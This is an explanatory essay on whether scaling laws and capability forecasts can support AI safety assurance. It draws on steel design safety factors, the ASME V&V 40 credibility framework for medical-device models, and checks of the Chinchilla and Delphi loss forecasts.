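# Can scaling laws and capability forecasts support AI safety assurance?

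## What a safety margin needs from a prediction

Scaling laws and capability forecasts are ways of predicting how well an AI system will perform before anyone has built or tested it. A scaling law is a fitted equation that relates a model's performance to the resources used to train it. A capability forecast is any prediction of what a system will be able to do, whether it comes from an equation, a trend line or a panel of experts. Safety assurance is the work of showing, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Older fields of engineering rely heavily on prediction for this work, because nobody can load every bridge until it breaks. Engineers can rely on their predictions because they have measured how wrong those predictions tend to be. It is not obvious that anyone has done this for predictions about AI.

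### A beam and its rating

The American Iron and Steel Institute's *Direct Strength Method (DSM) Design Guide* (2006) calculates the strength of a thin steel beam with a C-shaped cross-section, braced so that it can't buckle as a whole. The guide's equations predict a bending strength for each way the beam could still fail. The steel would yield at 127 kip-inches (a kip-inch is the bending effect of a thousand pounds of force on a one-inch lever). Local buckling, a rippling of the thin walls, would limit the beam to 94 kip-inches, and distortion of the whole cross-section would limit it to 93. The beam's predicted strength is the lowest of these figures, 93 kip-inches. The engineer relies on that prediction, dividing it by a safety factor of 1.67 to get an allowable load of 56 kip-inches.

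The safety factor has to cover variation in the steel and the loads, as well as error in the equations. When the equations are more accurate, the factor can be smaller. Informed Infrastructure's *AISI Publishes Report on LRFD and LSD Resistance Factors* describes a case in steel columns where statistically better strength predictions from the same design method led to higher resistance factors. A resistance factor multiplies the predicted strength, so a higher one means a smaller margin and less steel for the same job.

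There is also a limit on where the 1.67 applies. The guide reserves it for "pre-qualified" shapes, whose proportions fall within the limits of the available research. An engineer may still use the equations on an unusual shape, but must then divide by 2.00. If the beam above had fallen outside the limits, its rating would have dropped from 56 to about 46 kip-inches, with no change in its predicted strength. The engineer pays a sixth of the rating for not knowing. (These are the factors of 2006. The underlying standard has a later edition, the Steel Deck Institute's *North American Specification for the Design of Cold-Formed Steel Structural Members* (2024).)

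The rating therefore depends on a predicted value, a known error, and a range in which people have checked the prediction. Without a known error, the choice of 1.67 would be arbitrary.

### How a language model gets its abilities

In pretraining, one stage of building a large language model, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text. Pretraining loss is the model's average prediction error on text held back from training. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in pretraining. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per token, where parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model. By that rule, pretraining a model with a trillion parameters on about 17 trillion tokens takes 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP.

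Post-training is everything done to the model after pretraining, such as tuning it to follow instructions or rewarding it for correct answers. It matters a great deal for forecasting. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that post-training can substantially change task performance while pretraining compute stays the same, and that models with similar compute end up performing very differently.

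Researchers usually test what a finished model can do by running it on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. The score depends on elicitation, the effort put into getting the model's best performance. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) lists several ways to raise a score, such as asking the model to reason step by step, giving it a calculator or a search engine, or training it further on examples of the task. Users discovered some of these methods after release. A benchmark score is therefore closer to a lower bound on the model's ability than to a measurement of it, since more elicitation may raise the same model's score.

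Developers tie safety decisions to capability thresholds, levels of dangerous capability at which they say they will require stronger safeguards. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have such frameworks, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) recounts. Regulators have often used training compute as a stand-in for capability. The EU AI Act presumes systemic risk above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, which the trillion-parameter model above would exceed tenfold, and a US executive order, since revoked, set a reporting threshold at 10<sup>26</sup>. Compute is attractive because a developer knows it before training starts, whereas someone has to predict the capability that regulators worry about.

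A developer would use such a prediction in a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given setting. The system is presumed unsafe, and the developer has to argue otherwise. If the model is weak enough, the developer can make an "inability argument" that it could not cause catastrophic harm even if it tried, because it lacks certain dangerous capabilities.

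But a model that falls short today may not fall short in a year, after users have found better prompts and tools for it. Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case that includes a buffer for one year of expected improvement from prompting and scaffolding, and a further allowance for additional training. Scaffolding is the software that lets a model use tools and carry out long tasks. Once the buffer is used up, the developer must write a new case. The supporting evidence includes an extrapolation of trends. The sketch is only an illustration, and they do not claim that such a case would be sound. Still, the buffer is a safety margin in the same sense as the beam's, and its size comes from a forecast. If the forecast is too low, the buffer will run out early, perhaps without anyone noticing.

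### Three predictions that are easy to confuse

People use "predicting AI capabilities" to mean at least three different tasks, and they cite success at one as if it were success at another.

One use of scaling laws is to predict the pretraining loss of a larger model from smaller ones. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026), for instance, estimated scaling laws on models of 4 to 34 million parameters and held out a size of 268 million for the final test. Pretraining loss is an average over a great many tokens, so no single skill changes it much. That is presumably part of why it is so predictable, but it also means that a safety team can learn very little from a correct loss prediction about whether the model can find and exploit a software flaw.

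A second use of prediction is to estimate an ability that nobody has yet measured in an existing model. Suppose a developer has a model's scores in coding and mathematics, but the study that would show whether the model helps novices in a biology laboratory is expensive and takes months. The developer might estimate the study's result from those scores and from the records of other models. Because the model already exists and has been through post-training, anyone willing to pay for the study can check the estimate.

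Safety planning mostly requires predicting the abilities of a model that nobody has trained yet, so the compute, the data, the post-training and the tools that users will attach are all guesses too. Anderljung and colleagues recommend attempting this before a training run begins, with experiments on small versions of the model, so that the developer can add checkpoints or change course. But the developer can check the prediction only once the model exists, after deciding to train it.

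The distinction matters because particular abilities do not always improve as smoothly as loss. Anderljung and colleagues describe overall performance as improving smoothly with scale, while specific abilities, such as modular arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Farsi, sometimes improved suddenly. They acknowledge that this claim is contested. Some of the jumps come from scoring rules that give no credit for a nearly right answer. Lourie and colleagues conclude from the literature that choosing metrics carefully removes some of the irregularity but not all of it.

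### Inside the tested range and beyond it

Interpolation means predicting within the range of the data, and extrapolation means predicting outside it. With data from models of 4 to 34 million parameters, a prediction for a 20-million-parameter model is an interpolation, while one for a 268-million-parameter model is an extrapolation by a factor of about eight. Lourie and colleagues found that scaling laws hold at small sizes but that extrapolating the loss compounds small errors. For example, if a fitted curve is 5% off for each tenfold increase in compute, it is about 16% off after three such increases (1.05 cubed is about 1.158).

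Safety forecasters nearly always have to extrapolate, because the model they worry about is the next one. Even if a new model falls within the range of compute that earlier models covered, it may have gone through a kind of post-training that none of them did. A steel engineer working outside the checked range can follow a committee's rule and divide by 2.00. AI forecasters have no agreed equivalent of that number.

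### Which way to be wrong

With the beam, the dangerous mistake is to overestimate its strength. A dangerous capability is like the load on the beam, and the safeguards are like the steel, so the dangerous mistake here is to underestimate the capability.

A central estimate is a forecast that the outcome is about equally likely to exceed or fall short of. An upper bound is a forecast that the outcome should exceed only with a stated small probability. Take an invented case. A developer has promised stronger safeguards for any model that solves 60% of a set of hard hacking tasks, and its central estimate for the next model is 50%. It looks up twenty earlier forecasts made by the same method, and finds that the true score beat the forecast by more than 8 points only once. Its upper bound, at odds of about one in twenty, is then 58%, and it can go ahead with a thin margin of 2 points. Had the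 record been worse, with one miss in twenty larger than 15 points, the bound would have been 65% and the developer would need the safeguards ready. The central estimate is 50% in both cases. (Twenty forecasts is also a very small record on which to judge a one-in-twenty event.)

An overestimate of a model's capabilities wastes money and time, because the developer builds protection it did not need or holds back a useful product. Anderljung and colleagues accept that such precautions can slow beneficial innovation. But testing the finished model will expose the mistake, and the developer can then relax the precautions. The harm from an underestimate may be irreversible. In 2023, users posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA model, the files needed to run it, on several websites within about a week of its announcement. Anderljung and colleagues cite this as an example of how fast AI capabilities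 spread. They do not suggest that LLaMA was dangerous, but if it had been, improving the safeguards on Meta's own servers afterwards would not have protected anyone from the copies.

How far above the central estimate a developer should plan depends on how much worse it is to be unprepared than to prepare needlessly. Suppose each point of capability for which the developer is unprepared does *k* times as much harm as each point of needless preparation. Preparing for one more point is worthwhile as long as *k* times the chance that the outcome lies above that level exceeds the chance that it lies below. The developer should therefore prepare for the level that the outcome has a 1/(*k* + 1) chance of exceeding. If the two mistakes are equally harmful, that chance is one half, which gives the central estimate. If *k* = 19, it is one in twenty. This assumes that harm grows in proportion to the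 size of the miss, which is doubtful, since harm might jump once a model can carry out an attack from start to finish. Nobody knows *k*, either. But the calculation shows that someone who plans by the central estimate is treating the two mistakes as equally bad, probably unintentionally.

A developer can't get a useful safety margin by always forecasting the worst case. An upper bound of 100% on the hacking tasks would never be exceeded, but it wouldn't help the developer identify which models need the safeguards.

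### Whether to plan by such forecasts at all

Some researchers think that the trends are regular enough to plan by. Pretraining loss has fallen predictably over many orders of magnitude of scale. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* cites work in which accuracy on tasks also followed simple curves in training compute, under controlled conditions. Lourie and colleagues build on a related finding, that models pretrained on the same data have the same capabilities when they have the same loss, even if they differ in size and architecture. A developer that changes its data and post-training between one model and the next no longer meets the conditions under which these findings were made.

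Others doubt that anyone can forecast particular abilities well enough for safety. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) found that most tasks had no predictable scaling law, and that a law which held in one experimental setup could fail in another. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) explains that abilities which appear suddenly are hard to forecast because smaller models all perform about the same, so their scores show no trend to extrapolate. These findings are strong evidence against trusting a curve that nobody has checked on the task in question, but weaker evidence that forecasting is hopeless. The 2025 paper itself says that better techniques may overcome the difficulty.

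A more practical camp would rather measure often than forecast far ahead. Anderljung and colleagues suggest repeating a light risk assessment on deployed models every three months or so, though they also want predictions before training. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, published in Transformer, explains that an annual AI safety report backed by 30 countries is now updated between editions. That change concerns reporting more than testing, but the reasoning is much the same.

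Frequent testing can reduce the need for forecasting, but how much depends on how long the safeguards take to build. Suppose they take nine months and the developer tests its models every three months. If it decides not to start building after one test, it can reconsider at the next, but the safeguards would then be ready twelve months after the first test. To wait safely, it therefore needs a forecast that gives it confidence that none of its models will cross the threshold within those twelve months. If the safeguards took only two weeks to put in place, it would need to forecast only about three and a half months ahead.

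## Stating the decision that the forecast supports

In 2018, the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) published V&V 40, a verification and validation standard for deciding how far to trust the computer models that manufacturers use to show that medical devices are safe. Under V&V 40, the evidence a model needs depends on the decision it will inform, so a model can be adequate for one decision but not for another. Much of the standard also applies to capability forecasts, though its way of testing models mostly does not.

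### From a question to a risk score

The engineer begins with the question of interest, which *In silico trials* (Viceconti, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2021) defines as the specific question, decision or concern that the model will help to address. In *Assessing the credibility of computational modeling and simulation for medical devices*, Pathmanathan (2024) says this question should be about the real world rather than the model, and should be narrower than "Is the device safe?" His example asks whether a device will resist fatigue fracture under the worst radial loads its makers anticipate.

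The next step is to state the context of use, which is the model's specific role in answering the question. The statement covers what the engineer will model, how the output will contribute to the answer, and whether other evidence, such as bench tests or animal studies, will also count. The grading depends on that last item, which is easy to leave out.

The engineer then grades two things. Model influence is how much the answer rests on the model compared with the other evidence. Decision consequence is how much harm would follow if the decision turned out to be wrong. Together they give the model risk, which Goodin and Taskin (2026), in *Establishing the Credibility of Computational Models of Blood Pumps*, score from 1 to 5:

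| Decision consequence | Low influence | Medium influence | High influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Medium | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Low | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The name is a little misleading, because the score does not depend on how accurate the model is. Even an excellent model gets a 5 if a life depends on its output alone. When the consequence is high, the score is at least 3, however much other evidence there is.

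### How much evidence the score calls for

The model risk determines the credibility goals, which set how thorough the checks must be. Viceconti and colleagues sort the checks into three groups. Verification tests whether the software solves its equations correctly. Validation compares the model's output with real measurements. Applicability is how closely those measurements match the context of use, the situation in which people will use the model. For example, engineers may validate a model of bone growth around a hip implant by measuring strain in a synthetic bone on a bench, while the context of use involves living patients with varied anatomies.

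Each check can be done at several levels of rigour. For the number of samples in a validation test, Pathmanathan lists a single sample, several samples but too few for statistics, and a statistically relevant number. ASME's *V&V for Computational Modeling for Medical Devices*, a set of committee slides from before the standard came out, gives similar levels for comparing predictions with measurements. The weakest comparison is by eye. A better one calculates the differences, and the best also accounts for the uncertainty in both the prediction and the measurement. The engineer should aim for more rigour when the model risk is higher.

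The last step is the judgment of adequacy, when someone decides whether the evidence supports using the model for the stated purpose. Pathmanathan describes this as a subjective decision that draws on all the evidence and on engineering or clinical judgment. V&V 40 therefore still relies on judgment, but it makes the engineer write down the purpose and the stakes before seeing the results.

### The blood pump

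Goodin and Taskin retell a published example about a pump that supports a failing heart. The pump's spinning blades can rupture red blood cells, which is called hemolysis. The question of interest was whether the pump would keep hemolysis acceptably low compared with a pump already in clinical use. It had to work at 2 to 6 litres a minute and 2,500 to 3,500 revolutions a minute. The engineers had laboratory measurements at three operating conditions, each repeated five times. At two other extreme conditions, they had only a computer model of the blood flow.

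The model was the only basis for the verdict at those two conditions, so its influence was high. The consequence of a wrong verdict was also high, because a patient with a bad pump might need surgery to replace it. Together, these two ratings gave a model risk of 5.

The final judgment in the example rests on hypothetical results. Hemolysis was acceptable at the first tested condition, even after allowing for uncertainty in the model and the measurements, but it might have been too high at the second and third. The model's prediction was accepted at one of the two untested conditions, on the assumption that its error there was similar to its error at the first tested condition. The uncertainties at the other were too large to accept the prediction. The model therefore isn't credible across the whole operating range, and the engineers need more evidence, perhaps from animal tests.

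The assumption about the untested condition is the weakest part of the argument. Capability forecasters have to make a similar assumption when they use a method's errors on past AI models to estimate its unmeasured error on the next one.

Goodin and Taskin's second case shows how other evidence affects a model's risk rating. Engineers modeled a heart with an implanted pump to find pump speeds that would move enough blood and let the aortic valve open fully. A bad speed could lead to blood clots or death, so the consequence was again high. But animal and clinical trials would follow, so the model's influence was low and its risk was rated 3.

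### Where the method stops fitting

In the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) webinar *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2024), FDA senior scientist Pathmanathan pointed out V&V 40's hidden assumption that engineers will validate a model with prospective, well-controlled bench tests. An engineer can set a pump to 6 litres a minute and measure it five times. Nobody can run such a test on an AI model that doesn't exist yet, and hardly any developer would train a frontier model five times to see how much the results vary. A forecaster has to use models that other people built for their own reasons and with their own training methods.

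The webinar introduced guidance that the FDA had issued in November 2023, partly to get around this assumption. The guidance recognises eight kinds of evidence, including comparisons with animal, clinical and population data. But it covers only models built from first principles, such as the laws of physics or a known biological mechanism. It excludes standalone statistical models and machine learning, so scaling laws and trend lines, which are statistical models, would not qualify.

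There is good reason to treat the two kinds of model differently. The pump model solves the equations of fluid flow, which still apply at untested speeds, though its estimate of blood damage relies partly on a fitted formula. By contrast, the main reason to expect a scaling law to continue is that it has continued so far.

The 2023 guidance also distinguishes calibration from validation. Calibration means adjusting a model until it fits the data, while validation means testing it on data that wasn't used to build it. If a forecaster draws a trend line through the scores of twelve past AI models, the line's closeness to those scores is calibration, and validating it requires the score of a thirteenth model. Viceconti and colleagues add that a model that agrees with experiments can still be suspect if its form is very uncertain. For example, a straight line and an S-shaped curve may fit the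 same twelve scores equally well but predict very different scores for the next model.

### The FDA's draft for AI models

The FDA's draft *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (January 2025) covers AI models that companies use to produce evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. It does not address dangerous capabilities, but it is relevant here because the FDA took the question of interest, the context of use and the model risk from a standard written for physics-based models and applied them to models that learn from data. The four steps that follow are planning the checks, carrying them out, documenting the results and deciding whether the model is adequate.

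The FDA draft gives two hypothetical examples. Drug A can cause a life-threatening reaction, and in earlier trials every participant stayed under observation for 24 hours after a dose. The company now wants to use an AI model to identify low-risk participants, who could go home. The decision would rest on the model alone, and a mistake could leave someone without treatment during a dangerous reaction, so the FDA rates the model risk as high. Drug B comes in vials, and an AI system checks the fill level of each one from images. The wrong volume could lead to medication errors, so the consequence of a mistake is also high. But the company independently measures the volume in a sample of vials from each batch, so the AI system's influence is low and the overall risk is medium.

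Two of the draft's other concerns also apply to capability forecasts. The FDA asks for data that are relevant to the purpose and reliable. It also warns about drift, in which a model's performance changes because new inputs differ from its training data. Companies may have to maintain a model's credibility for as long as they use it. A capability forecast can similarly become outdated when developers change how they train their models.

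The FDA still listed the guidance as a draft in late July 2026, so it was neither the agency's settled advice nor a binding rule. Its future is unclear. Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*, reports that the commissioner who had championed AI at the agency has left, as has its chief AI officer, though the acting commissioner says that AI remains a top priority. The general approach may outlast the draft, since a clear context of use is one of the ten principles that the FDA and the European Medicines Agency set out in *Guiding Principles of Good AI Practice in Drug Development*.

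### Forecasts that AI assurance already uses

AI developers and regulators already use capability forecasts, and the grading helps to show how much they ask of them.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) contains the clearest duty to forecast. Developers can use the code voluntarily to show that they comply with the AI Act. Those that sign its safety chapter define tiers of systemic risk and estimate when they will have a model above the highest tier that any of their models has already reached. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and can draw on surveys or on forecasts made with other companies, but they must explain their assumptions and uncertainties. The duty is worded the same way however a developer uses the estimate. The forecast has little influence if the developer uses it only to plan its security work and tests each model anyway, but much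 more if the developer uses a distant date as a reason to put that work off.

Developers' safety frameworks have used forecasts in several ways. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework (2023) described forecasting as a way to gain lead time for safety and security measures. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 gave forecasts a bigger role. After finding that a model was below a capability threshold, Anthropic also had to judge whether the model was likely to stay below it until the next round of testing. This judgment included an informal forecast of how much the model's scores would rise with further training and elicitation. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (2024) relied on early-warning tests meant to flag a model some distance before it reached a threshold. Its forecast is implicit, because the warning comes early enough only if capabilities don't grow faster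 than the company expected. All three companies have since revised these documents.

The inability argument that Buhl and colleagues sketched, with its one-year buffer, also depends on a forecast. The developer has already tested the model, so the forecast has to cover only the improvement since the test, which is a smaller task than predicting a new model's capabilities from scratch.

A rule that developers need approval before they train a model would rely most heavily on forecasts. Anderljung and colleagues discuss licences for developing frontier models as well as for deploying them. A regulator deciding on a development licence couldn't test the model, because it wouldn't exist yet. The regulator could look at earlier models, small-scale experiments and the developer's plans, but would need a forecast to draw conclusions from them about the proposed model. The forecast's influence on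 the decision would therefore be high almost by definition. A forecast may be better than no check at all before training, as supporters could argue, but the model risk would still be 5 whenever the consequence was serious.

### A worked case: the cyber threshold

The developer in the earlier hacking example has a threshold of 60%, and its next evaluation is six months away. Suppose it says, "No model we train before the next evaluation will cross our cyber threshold."

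V&V 40 starts from a decision, but the statement is only a prediction. The decision here is presumably whether the developer can wait until the next evaluation to put the stronger safeguards in place. There is no need to grade the forecast if its result would change nothing.

Several terms in the statement also need definitions. "Model" should include internal versions and those that the developer has only fine-tuned, because a thief could steal them as easily as a released one. "Cross" should be defined by a test with a stated amount of elicitation. "The next evaluation" needs a date, because otherwise any delay in the evaluation would extend the period that the forecast covers.

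A forecast about a single model is not enough to support the claim that no model will cross the threshold. Suppose the developer trains three models and each has a 5% chance of crossing. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one crosses is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. If the three models tend to cross together, the probability is closer to 5%.

The developer could use the forecast in two ways:

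| | Forecast alone | Forecast plus tests during training |
|---|---|---|
| Question of interest | Can the stronger safeguards wait until the next evaluation? | The same |
| Role of the forecast | The only reason to expect the new models to stay below 60% | Covers progress between tests and gains from later post-training |
| Other evidence on the new models | None | Scores of partly trained models, with a rule to stop at an alarm level |
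| Model influence | High | Medium |
| Decision consequence | High | High |
| Model risk | 5 | 4 |

The consequence is high in both columns. If the forecast is too low, the developer will be using security designed for a weaker model to protect one that is good at breaking into computer systems, and a theft would be irreversible. Testing during training doesn't make that outcome less serious. In its 2025 draft, the FDA asks companies to grade the consequence of a wrong decision regardless of how they use the model.

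The influence in the second column is more debatable. As in the vial example, an independent test backs up the model, which might suggest "low". But the company samples finished vials, while this developer would be testing unfinished models, whose scores could still rise a good deal with post-training. A simple way to grade the influence is to ask what the developer would do without a forecast. If the tests are frequent and thorough enough that it would still be willing to wait, the influence is low and the model risk falls to 3. If it would start building the safeguards at once, the decision to wait depends heavily on the forecast.

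The tests must also be able to reveal errors in the forecast. If the developer uses the same hacking tasks and weak prompts for both, poor elicitation will lower the forecast and the test scores together, so their agreement would be very weak evidence that the forecast is accurate.

At a model risk of 5, the developer should aim for the top of the ladders. It would need the method's record on a statistically relevant number of later models, including some whose training resembled what it plans to do, with the uncertainty in both forecasts and scores. At 4 or 3 it could accept a thinner record. V&V 40 gives no numbers for any of this, and neither do its users in medicine, who settle it case by case. (NASA has a standard of its own for grading models and simulations, NASA-STD-7009B.)

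For the final judgment, the FDA has published a numerical test that suits decisions with a clear threshold, the FDA's *A "Threshold-based" Approach to Determining an Acceptance Criterion for Model Validation* (2024). It compares two distances:

- *E* = |prediction − measurement|, the model's error
- *Ω* = |threshold − prediction|, the prediction's distance from the safety threshold

The model passes if *E* is smaller than *Ω* and their confidence intervals don't overlap. A model can therefore be fairly inaccurate and still pass if its prediction is far from the danger.

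The developer's forecast for its next model is 50%, so *Ω* is 10 points. Suppose the interval for *Ω* runs from 7 to 13. The developer can't know *E* for a model it hasn't trained, so it has to use the method's average error on earlier models instead. If that average is 4 points, with an interval from 2 to 6, the forecast passes. If the average is 6 points, with an interval from 3 to 9, the forecast fails, even though 6 is less than 10.

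However, the test is too lenient for this purpose. Its interval describes the average error and narrows as past forecasts accumulate, so a method that is usually right but occasionally 15 points too low could pass easily, and those rare misses are what the developer is worried about. The test also treats forecasts that were too high and too low alike. The FDA offers it for quantities such as the shear stress that damages blood cells, and hasn't evaluated it for any specific context of use. It is perhaps best used to rule out forecasts, since one that fails even this test shouldn't be the reason for delaying safeguards.

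If the forecast fails, the developer can build the safeguards now, add more tests, or narrow its claim. ASME's committee slides allow for the last option, noting that engineers may need to redefine the context of use if they can't achieve their validation plan. The developer might restrict its claim to models that use no more training compute than the last one and the same post-training. This is legitimate if the developer then trains only such models, but not if it narrows the claim until the forecast passes and goes ahead with its original plans, which the forecast would not support.

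A developer that grades its own forecast also has a reason to rate the forecast's influence as low. The FDA strongly encourages drug companies to discuss the model risk and the planned checks with the agency early. An AI developer could similarly agree on the grades with an outside reviewer before making the forecast, when neither knows which grade would suit the developer.

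## Predicting pretraining loss from smaller training runs

A reviewer who followed V&V 40 would ask to compare a forecaster's earlier predictions with the measured results. AI forecasters can probably offer the most such comparisons for pretraining loss, which changes smoothly and is easy to measure. Developers also have a commercial reason to predict it, because they can usually afford to train a very large model only once.

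### Fitting a curve to a ladder of small models

The most widely used equation comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They were DeepMind researchers who wanted to know how to divide a fixed amount of compute between a larger model and more training text. The forecaster first trains a ladder, a set of small models of different sizes on different amounts of text. Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. The forecaster then fits this equation to the models' final losses:

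*L*(*N*, *D*) = *E* + *A*/*N*<sup>α</sup> + *B*/*D*<sup>β</sup>

*L* is the pretraining loss. For a single token it is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and the model's loss is the average over many tokens. The unit is the nat. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 14% would have a loss of about 1.97 nats. *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. The forecaster has to find the other five symbols, which are constants:

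- *E* is the floor, the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text. Nobody can predict text perfectly, so the floor is above zero. (It has nothing to do with the *E* in the FDA's threshold test, which was a model's error.)
- *A* and α describe the cost of having a model of limited size. If α is 0.35, making the model ten times larger shrinks this term to 45% of what it was.
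- *B* and β do the same for the limited amount of training text.

The forecaster chooses the constants that minimise the fitting loss, which measures how far the curve is from the ladder's measured losses and is distinct from the pretraining loss. For each run, the forecaster takes the difference between the logarithms of the predicted and measured losses, which is roughly the percentage error. Hoffmann and colleagues use the Huber loss, which squares this difference if it is below about 0.1% but grows only linearly beyond that. A 1% error then counts 19 times as much as a 0.1% error. If every difference were squared, it would count 100 times as much, and a few odd runs could pull the whole curve towards them.

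A computer finds the constants by starting from a guess and adjusting it until no small change improves the fit. This search can easily get stuck on constants that fit only moderately well, so forecasters repeat it from many starting points and keep the best fit. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues used a grid of 4,500 starting points when they tried to replicate the original fit in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), and got different constants from the original paper's.

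### The same model under two sets of constants

Hoffmann and colleagues used their results to design Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters that they trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. (An earlier scaling law, from 2020, had favoured larger models and less text.) Chinchilla was far outside the ladder in both size and text, so the equation has to extrapolate to reach it. These are the two versions of the equation:

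- Original: *L* = 1.6934 + 406.4/*N*<sup>0.3392</sup> + 410.7/*D*<sup>0.2849</sup>
- Refit: *L* = 1.8172 + 482.01/*N*<sup>0.3478</sup> + 2085.43/*D*<sup>0.3658</sup>

With *N* = 7 × 10<sup>10</sup> and *D* = 1.4 × 10<sup>12</sup>, the original gives 1.6934 + 0.0852 + 0.1423 ≈ 1.921 nats. The refit gives 1.8172 + 0.0815 + 0.0752 ≈ 1.974. The same calculation for a smaller and a larger model shows where the difference comes from:

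| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Original | Refit | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters, 20 billion tokens | 1.2 × 10<sup>20</sup> | 2.531 | 2.530 | Under 0.001 |
| Chinchilla | 5.9 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 1.921 | 1.974 | 0.053 |
| 1 trillion parameters, 17 trillion tokens | 1.0 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 1.798 | 1.880 | 0.082 |

The two versions predict almost the same loss for the smallest model, which is within the range of the ladder, but they divide that loss differently. The original has a floor of 1.69 nats and gets 0.84 from the other two terms, while the refit has a floor of 1.82 and gets 0.71 from the others. Only those other two terms shrink as models grow, so the difference in floors increasingly determines how far apart the predictions are. Checking either curve against the small model would not have revealed this.

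Besiroglu and colleagues didn't have the original data, so they recovered 245 runs from a figure in the paper by reading each dot's position and converting its colour into a loss. They excluded five outliers. They found that the paper rounds β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the text term by about 13% for a model trained on 100 billion tokens. (The table above uses the unrounded constants, which they found in the paper's source file.) They also found that the fitting software had stopped too early, which the original team later confirmed.

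Stopping early also made the fit look far more certain than it was. Hoffmann and colleagues reported an interval of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent that governs how the best model size grows with compute. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that an interval that narrow would require about 600,000 training runs, and their own interval was roughly 50 times wider. For assurance, this false precision is arguably worse than the wrong constants, because a safety margin depends on the stated error.

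The refit is more believable because it implies that developers should train on about 20 tokens per parameter, which matches how Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla and the results of their two other methods. Their original constants imply about 70. But the refit's constants are uncertain too. Its *B* of 2,085 has a standard error of 1,293. To check some fitting software, *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) fits 217 of the smaller Chinchilla runs and estimates a floor of 1.89 to 1.91. If that floor were right, no model could reach the 1.88 that the refit predicts for the trillion-parameter model.

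### Forecasts checked against finished runs

OpenAI reported the best-known success in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Its researchers fitted a simpler equation, *L*(*C*) = *aC<sup>b</sup>* + *c*, where *C* is training compute and *c* is the floor. They used models trained by the same methods as GPT-4 but with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, and without using any partial results, they predicted its final loss on OpenAI's own code that was not in the training data. They describe the accuracy as high and show the result on a graph. The extrapolation covered an impressive distance, but it is a single forecast that the developer chose to publish, so outsiders can't judge from it how often such forecasts fail.

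The best public evidence since then comes from Delphi, an open set of models from the Marin project. The team registered its loss forecast for the largest run in advance, so it couldn't adjust the curve after seeing the result. That run trained a model with 25 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens, using about 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. The forecast was based on models trained with 300 times less compute and was within 0.2% of the final loss, according to the Marin Community's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, the documentation for one of the smaller models.

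In an outside check by *Meta Models* (2026), the Delphi team's forecasts for all seven of its larger runs missed by an average of 0.018 nats. In the same check, Chinchilla's equation, fitted to 81 of the small runs, missed by an average of 0.149 nats, about eight times as much. Both forecasts extrapolated from small Delphi models, so the difference presumably comes from the equation and how it was fitted. A successful forecast is therefore much stronger evidence for the particular procedure used than for scaling laws in general.

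OpenAI built its infrastructure to make training predictable. For the same reason, the Delphi team set each model's learning rate (the size of its adjustments during training) by a rule that accounts for the length of the run. The same kind of control seems to work outside language. *Predict before you train* (2026) fitted the equation to models of particle collisions and then predicted the loss of five larger ones, with up to 113 times the compute, to within 0.7%.

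Forecasts have been less accurate when the models have less in common. MIT EECS's *How to build AI scaling laws for efficient LLM training* describes a study in which Choshen, Zhang and Andreas fitted over 1,000 scaling laws to 485 models from 40 families. They concluded that random variation between training runs limits forecasters to an error of about 4% at best, and that forecasts with errors of up to 20% are still useful for deciding how to spend a training budget. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested Chinchilla's equation on its original data and found that its predictions got worse as the compute gap widened between the runs used to fit it and the runs being predicted.

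The MIT study suggests training the large model on about 30% of its data and extrapolating its final loss from there. This could help a safety team decide whether to stop training before the model is finished, though the forecast comes too late to inform the decision to start.

### How much compute a small miss is worth

An error of 1% or 4% in predicted loss can matter, because when a model is close to its irreducible loss, even a small difference in loss can correspond to a large difference in compute.

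If a developer splits its compute *C* optimally between model size and training text, the part of the loss above the floor shrinks in proportion to *C*<sup>−γ</sup>, where γ = αβ/(α + β). *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) puts γ at about 0.154, and the refit's constants give 0.178. Even with the higher value, halving the part above the floor takes almost 50 times as much compute (2<sup>1/0.178</sup> ≈ 49).

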